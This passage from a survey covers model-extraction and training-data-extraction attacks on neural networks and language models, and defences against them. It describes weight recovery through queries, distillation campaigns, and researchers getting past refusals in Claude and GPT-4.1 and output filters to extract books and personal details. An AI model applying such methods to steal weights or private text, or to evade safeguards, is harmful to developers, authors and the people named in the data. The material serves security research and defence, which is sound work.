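In a paper at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT 2026, Liu and colleagues found ways around both problems. They also combined two methods of finding the signs, because one alone could fail on some neurons. Their attack is the first to recover signatures and signs together in polynomial time. It consistently extracted at least eight layers of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the digit and small-photograph datasets used in earlier experiments.

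These networks were narrow, with eight hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons each in the 2025 version of *Navigating the Deep*. One of the wider ones takes a 784-pixel image of a digit and has about 14,500 weights and biases, mostly in the first layer. On an ordinary desktop processor, the attack recovered every weight in that layer in 2 hours and 46 minutes, using about 5.4 million queries. The second layer took less than eight minutes and about 530,000 queries.

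Even so, the attack didn't recover every weight in this network. After 36 hours, it had found at least 37.5% of the weights in one deeper layer but hadn't finished. The researchers count "effective neurons" separately from the full set of weights. This is reasonable if the aim is a working copy, because some weights have little or no effect on the answers.

### Precision and access

An attacker recording a chip's emissions needs many traces mainly to average out noise. The answers of a small network contain almost no noise, because they are its intended output and the attacker receives them as numbers. Answers from large services are slightly noisier. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return different scores for the same query, perhaps because different machines had handled it. The main limits on extracting a model from its answers are the number of queries and the precision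 of the answers.

Precision matters because the attacker measures rates of change by comparing answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose the answer is 8, the true rate is 2, and the attacker increases the input by 0.001. The answer should rise to 8.002. But 16-bit numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so the computer rounds the answer back to 8 and the attacker sees no change. A larger step would help, but it might cross another bend. With 64-bit numbers, the gap is about 0.000000000000002 and the problem practically disappears.

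Khilar's noise test on the last layer of a language model shows a similar difference between coarse and exact facts. The method still found the correct hidden size of 64 when the noise was as strong as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

Some attacks on ReLU networks need much less information per answer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses only the network's output label, such as "cat", without any scores. Its experiments used 64-bit precision and assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The target had four hidden layers and classified 52% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about normal for such a simple design but far below what better designs achieve.

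*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) drops the assumption that earlier layers have been recovered perfectly. Its attack recovers trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, except for neurons that rarely or never activate. The copies gave the same label as the originals for more than 98% of random inputs. The attack still needs many queries because each label reveals little information.

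Like the attacks on emissions, most of this work assumes that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes an attack that tries different widths for each layer and keeps the one that fits. In the worst case, this multiplies the time needed to extract a layer by the number of neurons in it. The tests included a network with 80 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons.

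None of these attacks comes close to extracting a commercial language model, and Carlini and colleagues list several reasons. Language models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by 0.001. Most use other activation functions and contain components the attacks can't handle, such as attention between tokens. They return scores with limited precision, if they return any, and they are many orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have extracted this way.

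### Copies trained on a model's answers

A competitor may not care about the weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish copies that match the target's accuracy on some task from copies that give the same answers as the target on every input. Someone who wants to sell a good coding assistant needs only the first kind, and can get it by asking the target many coding questions and training another model on the replies. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

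In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks.

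Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, account and request data, and in some cases what other companies had seen on their platforms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half its traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded when the article appeared.

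In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic published more figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table lists them as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), and adds daily averages because the periods differ so much. Each total is a minimum.

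| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These numbers for DeepSeek and Moonshot are far higher than February's. The campaigns may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them. The Alibaba total covers some of the same period as the one in the June letter, so the two may count some of the same exchanges.

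Others have made accusations too. In an advisory on 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies and alleged that Chinese firms had also targeted the GPT, Gemini and Grok models. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian points out that distillation is common across the industry and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

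The public evidence comes mostly from the accusers. Anthropic has a commercial interest and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Outsiders can't examine the account data behind its attributions. But its claims are quite specific, and OpenAI and the US agencies have made similar ones.

### What a copy inherits

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies gained from them. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its February statement includes no measurement. EconoTimes also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. MiniMax switched quickly to the new model, which suggests that it at least considered the answers valuable.

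The amount of text is small compared with ordinary training data. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek used over 200 times as many to train its V4 models. Even if the true average were several times higher, a model trained on the answers would have learned most of its language and general knowledge elsewhere. The answers can still have a large effect if they concentrate on skills that are hard to learn from ordinary text, such as using tools over many steps.

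A copy can also match the original on every question the competitor asked but differ on others. Suppose the competitor tries to copy the single ReLU neuron from the earlier example, but all their inputs give an output of 0. A copy that always outputs 0 would match every answer they collected but be wrong for any input where the neuron's output isn't 0.

Safety training may be lost in much the same way. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards such as Claude's refusal to help with biological weapons. This is plausible, because a competitor who asks only about coding collects few examples of such refusals. But Anthropic's statement includes no test of a distilled model, and a developer could add its own safeguards.

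An attacker cannot make a useful copy of a cipher's behaviour without the secret key. Someone could collect millions of messages encrypted with AES under one key and still be unable to encrypt the next one, because the output must be exactly right. By contrast, a language model gives similar answers to similar questions, so a copy trained on those answers can do well on new questions. A competitor can judge the copy by testing it on real tasks, without checking whether any of its weights match the original's. If the two models have different architectures, there may be no meaningful way to compare their weights.

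## Recovering training text from production language models

A language model's answers can also contain verbatim passages from its training data. The attacker then needs no probe or copy of the model, because the secret appears as readable text in the output.

Training text can be recovered from a language model because the model memorises some of it. After "To be, or not to be, that is the", a model puts nearly all its probability on "question", whereas after an ordinary opening such as "She walked into the", it spreads its probability over "room", "kitchen" and many other tokens. Each time a passage appears in the training data, training raises the probability of each next token in it, so a model is most likely to memorise passages that appear many times. This is why developers try to remove duplicates.

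A model has memorised a passage if training has given that passage an unusually high probability. The passage is extractable if someone can get the model to output it in a realistic number of attempts. A passage can be memorised without being extractable, because even a high probability for each token may leave little chance that the model outputs the whole passage correctly.

### From one token to a whole passage

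To output a passage exactly, the model has to pick the right token every time. If p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on, the chance of a 50-token passage is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.99, P is about 61%, and an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. If every token has a probability of 0.9, P is about 0.5%, or roughly one success in 200 attempts. For 100 tokens at 0.9 each, P is about 0.003%.

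Fifty tokens is also the usual minimum for a claim of extraction. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this is about 37 words, long enough to make a chance match very unlikely. A model can easily produce five words of a novel it wasn't trained on.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, using $200 of queries. The passages included poems, code, research paper abstracts and people's contact details, and the longest was over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 answers the researchers checked for personal information, 16.9% contained personal information that the model had memorised.

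In an ordinary test, the chat model looked safe because only 0.02% of its tokens were part of a 50-token sequence copied from public web text. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. The attack made the chat model stop behaving like a chatbot, and it then produced training text about 150 times as often as before.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked the model's output against four public datasets built for training other language models. They combined these into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after comparing the datasets with news articles written later. Apart from quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe.

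The dataset search missed many outputs that appear on the web. The team also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found matches for 150, compared with 70 in the datasets. The other 344 could be text the model invented, or real training text that is no longer online or never was.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then began flagging the type of request they had used as a violation of its terms, according to the technology site 404 Media. Another site, Neowin, pointed out that the written terms prohibited only automated extraction. Blocking a request doesn't remove anything from the weights. In 2025 the researchers published a successor paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, with two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from production models.

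### How much of a book a model can hold

Averages over a training set can hide large differences between individual works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured memorization of 200 books individually, in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training.

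The researchers moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens of the real text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Because they had the model's weights, they could calculate this probability directly instead of generating the passage repeatedly. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable passage.

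Most of the models memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, although only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from it. The table shows how coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* changes with a stricter threshold.

| Model | P at least 1% | P at least 10% | P at least 50% |
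|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on Books3. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model at all of these thresholds. So knowing that a model trained on a book is weak evidence that it memorised the book. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size.

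Coverage also depends on how much of the real text each prompt contains. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. This kind of test is useful for measuring memorisation, but a thief would gain little from it, because anyone who can supply all those prompts already has most of the book.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to regenerate a whole book from its first few words. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

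### Memorised or merely predictable

A high probability isn't enough to prove memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues ran the same measurement on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a formal test. The researchers collect passages that resemble the suspected one but that the model can't have trained on, and calculate the model's probability for each. With 999 such passages and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they claim memorisation only if the suspected passage scores higher than at least 990 of them.

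The likelihood ratio attack tests a training record by comparing many models on it. This test needs no shadow models because it compares many passages on one model, but it does need well-matched passages that the model was not trained on.

A model can sometimes correctly continue a short passage it never trained on. OLMo 2 32B, a larger version of the model Banaei and colleagues used, produced the correct next ten tokens for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 1.8% of comparable passages it hadn't trained on. About a quarter of the apparent successes were therefore probably good predictions rather than recovered training text.

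When the test was applied to 50-token passages from books, a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to support a claim that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the passage. This is equivalent to an average of only 29% to 38% per token, but comparable unseen text scored even lower. Nobody could extract such a passage by repeated prompting, since even at 10⁻²¹ it would take about a billion trillion attempts. Someone who has the weights and the passage can still detect that the model memorised it.

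### Books in production models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether chatbots still reproduce long passages despite these safeguards. They tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

These services returned text without the probabilities, so the researchers couldn't calculate P. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and measured how much of the rest it produced. They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

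| Model | Refused at first? | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The team first had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. Gemini complied at the start, but its output filter later interrupted some runs.

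Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. *Harry Potter* was one of the most successful cases. Claude produced more than 94% of it and of *1984*, which are both still in copyright in the United States, and more than 94% of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words, because the book is long.

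As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it. None of the models could continue it correctly even for a short stretch.

Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, so they warn against using the results to rank the companies. GPT-4.1's figure, for example, is low mostly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive procedure recovered further text from it, so it had memorised more than the main test revealed.

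The figures also aren't directly comparable with those for open models. The test that measured 96% coverage for Llama supplied real text before every passage, while Claude reached 95.8% given only the opening. The copy of *Harry Potter* regenerated from Llama is a fairer comparison.

The team notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, although the paper doesn't link its removal to the disclosure. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

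These results cast doubt on what some companies have told regulators. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. A German court ruled in November 2025 that memorised song lyrics inside a model can be an infringing copy; OpenAI has appealed. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. By that standard, a court could find that one model contains a copy of a book and another does not.

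### What an open model reveals about a closed one

An attacker can't inspect the weights of a commercial model but can study open models in detail. Studying them would resemble profiling if passages that one model has memorised were also likely to be memorised by another.

Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the beginning of each to a related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly 75% of the time. ChatGPT did so only 3.5% of the time in the same test, although it had produced all of these passages during the attack. Both models had evidently memorised the same text, and the chatbot training mainly made this memorisation harder to detect.

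Models from different companies have less memorised text in common, but there is some overlap. In the 2025 study of open models, the seven largest, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear widely online, so an attacker could expect a closed model to have memorised them too.

Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and all four production models reproduced parts of at least some. An open model can therefore be used to find good candidates, but measuring how reliable this method is would also require a good sample of books that Llama had not memorised.

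*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 copyrighted books. The amount of text recovered from each book correlated between the models at 0.90 or higher, and reached 85% to 90% for some books.

Those headline figures are probably too high. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words, pooled across 100 answers for each excerpt. In the tests on authors not included in the extra training, 77% of the counted words came from matches of five to nine words, and only 6% from matches of 50 or more. Cooper argues that such short matches don't show memorisation and that the models' instructions, which included detailed summaries of the text, may have supplied some of the wording. Liu and colleagues did remove phrases that also appeared in the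 instructions and compared the results with unrelated books, but Cooper considers these controls inadequate.

The same problem could inflate the correlation. All three models received the same summaries, so a summary that revealed a lot of the wording would have raised all three scores together. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. They cover 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's case, so substantial memorisation in closed models isn't in doubt. (Cooper is also an author of most of the other studies of extraction described here, including the ones on production models.)

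Open models are a poorer guide to how much of a text another model has memorised. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but 4% and 6% in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An attacker who knows that a book is popular and that a company trained on it still can't predict from Llama how much of the book a new model will produce.

### Why the attacker can't choose any record

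These attacks are not profiling in the strict sense, because the attacker reads the training text directly from the model's output. In a profiled attack on a cipher, the attacker needs the profile to infer a likely key byte from a power reading. An attacker can use an open model to choose which paragraphs to try, but it can't supply the text of a paragraph that the closed model never memorised.

A key-recovery attacker can also target any byte of the key, whereas someone extracting training text is limited to what the model memorised. They can ask for a particular book and still get almost nothing, as in most of Ahmed and colleagues' attempts. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT gave even less control, because it produced a mixture of texts that the researchers hadn't selected. These included the personal details of dozens of people, but the researchers had no way to request a particular person's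 details.

An attack can also fail to extract text that a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, with random snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. The output contained only 35% of a set of passages that the model was known to complete when given the text that precedes them in the training data.

The attacker then has to work out which output is genuine training text. The researchers in the book studies could do this because they had the books. None of GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* matched the novel closely enough to count as recovered text, but it used the right characters and described similar events, so it might have convinced an attacker who had no copy. Nasr and colleagues also saw ChatGPT merge two memorised texts, such as two software licences, into one.

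Membership inference can help somewhat when there is no reference copy. Nasr and colleagues scored ChatGPT's outputs by comparing how predictable each was to a language model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. At the strictest setting, they found more than 30% of the selected outputs on the web. The rest may have included real private text, but a web search can't confirm that. If a chatbot produces what looks like a patient's medical letter, an attacker who has never seen the original may have no way to tell whether the model memorised it, combined it from several letters or made it up.

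## Protecting a key and protecting a model

Chip designers protect a cipher key mainly by adding randomness, so that the same key no longer leaves the same trace, or by replacing the key before an attacker has recorded enough traces. Researchers have tried to apply these methods to neural networks, with mixed results. Training data and model answers need different defences, because a provider can't simply hide what its model has learned or the answers it sells.

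### Splitting a secret into random shares

In masking, the chip splits a secret value into random shares and computes with each share separately. To hide a secret bit s, it can draw a random bit r and store r and s ⊕ r. The two shares are equal if s is 0 and differ if s is 1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so an attacker has to combine readings of both to learn s.

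Take the earlier chip that leaks 4 on average for one value and 5 for the other. The attacker can subtract 4.5 from each share's reading and multiply the two results. The product averages +0.25 when the shares are equal and −0.25 when they differ, but multiplying the readings also multiplies their noise. If the noise has a large standard deviation σ and there are m shares, the number of traces needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 is roughly

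n ≈ 14σ² × (4σ²)^(m − 1)

so each extra share multiplies it by 4σ². With σ = 10, the numbers are:

| Shares | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 1,400 |
| 2 | 550,000 |
| 3 | 220 million |

With σ = 0.1, the attacker could read both shares from a single trace and combine them, so masking would hardly help. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues also say in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (2012) that masking is effective only with enough measurement noise.

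In *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, Masure and Standaert write that the difficulty of an attack grows exponentially with the number of shares, up to some limits, while the defender's running time and memory grow roughly quadratically. The chip multiplies two masked values by multiplying every share of one by every share of the other, so two values with three shares each take nine multiplications. Their security proof assumes that the chip can refresh its random shares without leaking anything, which they accept is unrealistic.

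### Shuffling the work and changing the key

An AES chip looks up 16 bytes in its table, and the order doesn't affect the result. With shuffling, the chip picks one of about 21 trillion possible orders at random for each encryption. An attacker who watches one moment in the trace then sees the byte they want only one time in 16. This divides the correlation by 16, so they need about 256 times as many traces. If they add up the measurements from all 16 moments, they need only about 16 times as many.

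The most efficient fully shuffled version that Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues built took 6,934 clock cycles, compared with 2,739 without protection. A variant with less overhead keeps the usual order and randomises only the starting point. This allows only 16 orders, and in their experiment the variant could be as easy to attack as an unprotected chip because the traces also leaked information about the starting point. Even full shuffling only amplifies existing noise.

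Changing the key limits how much evidence the attacker can collect about any one key. If the attacker needs 1,400 traces and the device changes its key after 100, the evidence about each key typically gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1. A new 128-bit key is very easy to generate, although both parties have to agree on it. But an attacker with a very good profile may need only one trace, as the attack on RC4 showed.

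Changing keys also fails to account for the plaintext, the message that encryption is meant to protect, as Unterluggauer, Werner and Mangard point out in *Side-Channel Plaintext-Recovery Attacks on Leakage-Resilient Encryption*. The device may process the same message under many different keys.

A model's weights are more like a secret message than the key used to encrypt it, because the weights are themselves what a thief wants. A key is valuable only for what it opens, so its owner can replace a stolen key and stop the thief from reading anything encrypted later. A developer can pay for another training run to replace stolen weights, but the thief's copy will still work. The device running the model also can't limit how often it uses the weights, because it needs them for every answer.

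### Masked and shuffled neural networks

Weighted sums are easy to mask. Suppose a chip's numbers wrap around to 0 after 255, and it has to multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 3. It can split the weight into two random shares, such as 200 and 61, which add up to 261 and wrap to 5. Multiplying each share by 3 gives 88 and 183 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, so the chip gets the right answer without ever handling the number 5.

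Activation functions are harder because the result of ReLU depends on whether the total is negative, which neither share alone reveals. The chip therefore needs extra circuits to determine the sign without exposing the total.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) summarises the overhead of masking. An early masked design took twice as long to run and used 2.7 times as many look-up tables, the basic building blocks of a programmable chip. When the designers extended masking to the entire network, it took 3.5 times as long and used 5.9 times the chip area. They later found a more efficient method, but other researchers broke an implementation of this kind by exploiting power leakage caused by heat.

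Cryptographers can also give the shares to separate computers, so that no computer sees the secret unless they pool their shares. Running a large model this way is very slow. Zhou and colleagues report that the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token.

Shuffling adds less overhead. A network can add the products in a weighted sum in any order, so shuffling randomizes the order, which an attacker needs to know to recover weights from the running total. Early software versions used the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which swaps each item in a list with a randomly chosen one. They chose that item by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder, but the chip's power use during the division revealed the numbers. Attackers could then put the pieces of the power trace back in order.

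Puškáč and colleagues fixed this by masking the remainder. Their protected network ran 4% to 10% slower than an unprotected one. On a microcontroller, correlation analysis recovered an unprotected weight from a few hundred traces but failed to recover a protected one even with 50,000.

That is a good result for the overhead, but the test network had only seven inputs and 12 neurons. The attacker could still count the layers and neurons and recover the sign of the weight. The team tested only a non-profiled attack and left more elaborate processing of the traces to future work. Shuffling also relies on the chip calculating its products one after another, whereas a GPU calculates many at once.

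### Swapping weights on an Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU is a chip that runs neural networks in small devices. Developers can't change its circuits or add instructions, which rules out most earlier defences. In the 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues instead defend the model by changing how the developer trains it. They assume an attacker who has the device, knows the architecture and can choose the inputs.

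The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each at random every time it runs. Training also picks versions at random and updates only those, so every version learns to work with every version of the other layers. An extra term in the training objective makes the versions differ more from one another. Three versions of each of ten layers give 59,049 possible combinations.

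Switching between versions of each layer from run to run is the closest anyone has come to changing a model's key. However, the versions work in any combination, so a thief who recovered one version of each layer would have a working model.

Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a standard statistical test. It compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

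Here μ is the average reading, σ² its variance and N the number of traces. The subscripts f and r mark the fixed and random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as leakage. In their mathematical model, swapping versions leaves the difference between the averages unchanged but increases the variance, so the score falls.

On a two-layer digit classifier, two versions reduced the peak score in the second layer from 312 to 101. Since the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker would need about 9.5 times as many traces to reach the old score. In the first layer, the peak fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute this to leakage from the input, which the method isn't designed to hide.

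Eight versions, pushed much further apart, brought the scores for most of the second layer below 4.5. But that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, a reduction that alone would lower a score by a factor of about 2.2. Kurian and colleagues also didn't try to recover any weights, so the results don't show how many traces a successful attack would need.

| Network | Versions per protected layer | Running time | Model size | Accuracy without / with protection |
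|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 96.6% / 97.2% |
| Digit classifier | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 96.6% / 96.1% |
| Small-photograph classifier | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 72.4% / 71.9% |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 87.4% / 87.1% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the slowdown could rule the method out for a camera that has to react quickly. Part of the slowdown occurs because the chip can't select a convolutional layer's weights while running, so it has to compute all the versions in random order and keep one result. Two versions have only two possible orders, and three have six. Having few possible orders was also the weakness of the lower-overhead shuffling in AES.

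### Scattering the weights in a GPU's memory

In a data centre, somebody with access to the hardware may be able to copy the weights directly from a GPU's memory or from the connection that carries them there. The attacker reads the weights themselves, so this isn't a side channel in the usual sense. Serving software makes the theft easier by storing each layer in one continuous stretch of memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) breaks up this layout.

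CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pieces. It can scatter them again while the model is running. The serving software records where each piece is, so the model's answers don't change. CloakLM also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who copied the memory, knew the architecture and had one correct answer to check against. In about eight hours, this attacker could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. In a second test, the team simulated an attacker listening to the connection while a small classifier loaded. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between two categories.

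The added delays are short. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Scattering the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the team measured no slowdown afterwards unless they repeated it very often.

The protection is also limited. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is still quick. The weights remain unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They assume the attacker doesn't control the computer running the model, and they exclude power measurements. Scattering the weights doesn't change the arithmetic the GPU performs with them, so it gives no obvious protection against a probe.

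Confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent GPUs, encrypts the weights on their way to the GPU and restricts access to its memory. Zhou and colleagues put the slowdown below 7% for most language-model queries, while Jain and colleagues cite 10% to 20%. The weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long.

None of these measures stops every ordinary break-in. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes thefts through stolen passwords or bribed employees, which don't require side-channel leakage.

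### Limiting what one record can change

The power measurements showed that hiding a model's outputs doesn't necessarily protect its training data. Differential privacy is applied earlier, during training, to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The usual method caps how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then adds random noise to hide movements of that size.

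For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models, the training method M has to satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Now let S be all the models for which a membership test would say "yes". The left side is then the test's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. Ignoring δ,

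true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

At a 1% false-positive rate, no test can identify more than 2.7% of the members if ε = 1, or 7.4% if ε = 2. Sanjaya and Mishra's power attack identified 20% of the members at that rate in its best case on one chip. Any ε below about 3 would have ruled out that result. With ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit at that rate.

The same limit applies to power traces if the training data affects them only through the trained weights. The probability of a trace is then

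P(trace | data) = Σ P(trace | weights) × P(weights | data)

where the sum covers all the weights that training could have produced. Once the weights are fixed, the data has no further effect on the trace. Adding a record changes the probability of each set of weights by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't change the probability of any trace by more than that.

Suppose training can produce only two models, A and B. It produces A 60% of the time if a certain record is in the data and 40% of the time if it is not. The largest ratio between these probabilities is 1.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.4. An attacker has a power test that outputs "member" for 90% of traces from A and 10% of traces from B. Its true-positive rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and its false-positive rate is 42%. The ratio of these rates is about 1.4, which is below the limit of 1.5. An attacker with a perfect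 probe and unlimited recordings could always tell A from B, but would only reach a ratio of 1.5.

The argument fails if the training data can affect what the attacker observes other than through the model. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that deduplicating the training data and filtering the output can invalidate guarantees proved for the model alone. For example, a filter that blocks passages from the training data has to compare answers with that data, so a blocked answer can reveal that a passage was in the training data, however privately the developer trained the model.

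Privacy protection also reduces accuracy. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights published in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It answered about 11% of trivia test questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google described its overall performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. But Google detected no memorisation when it gave the model the openings of training passages.

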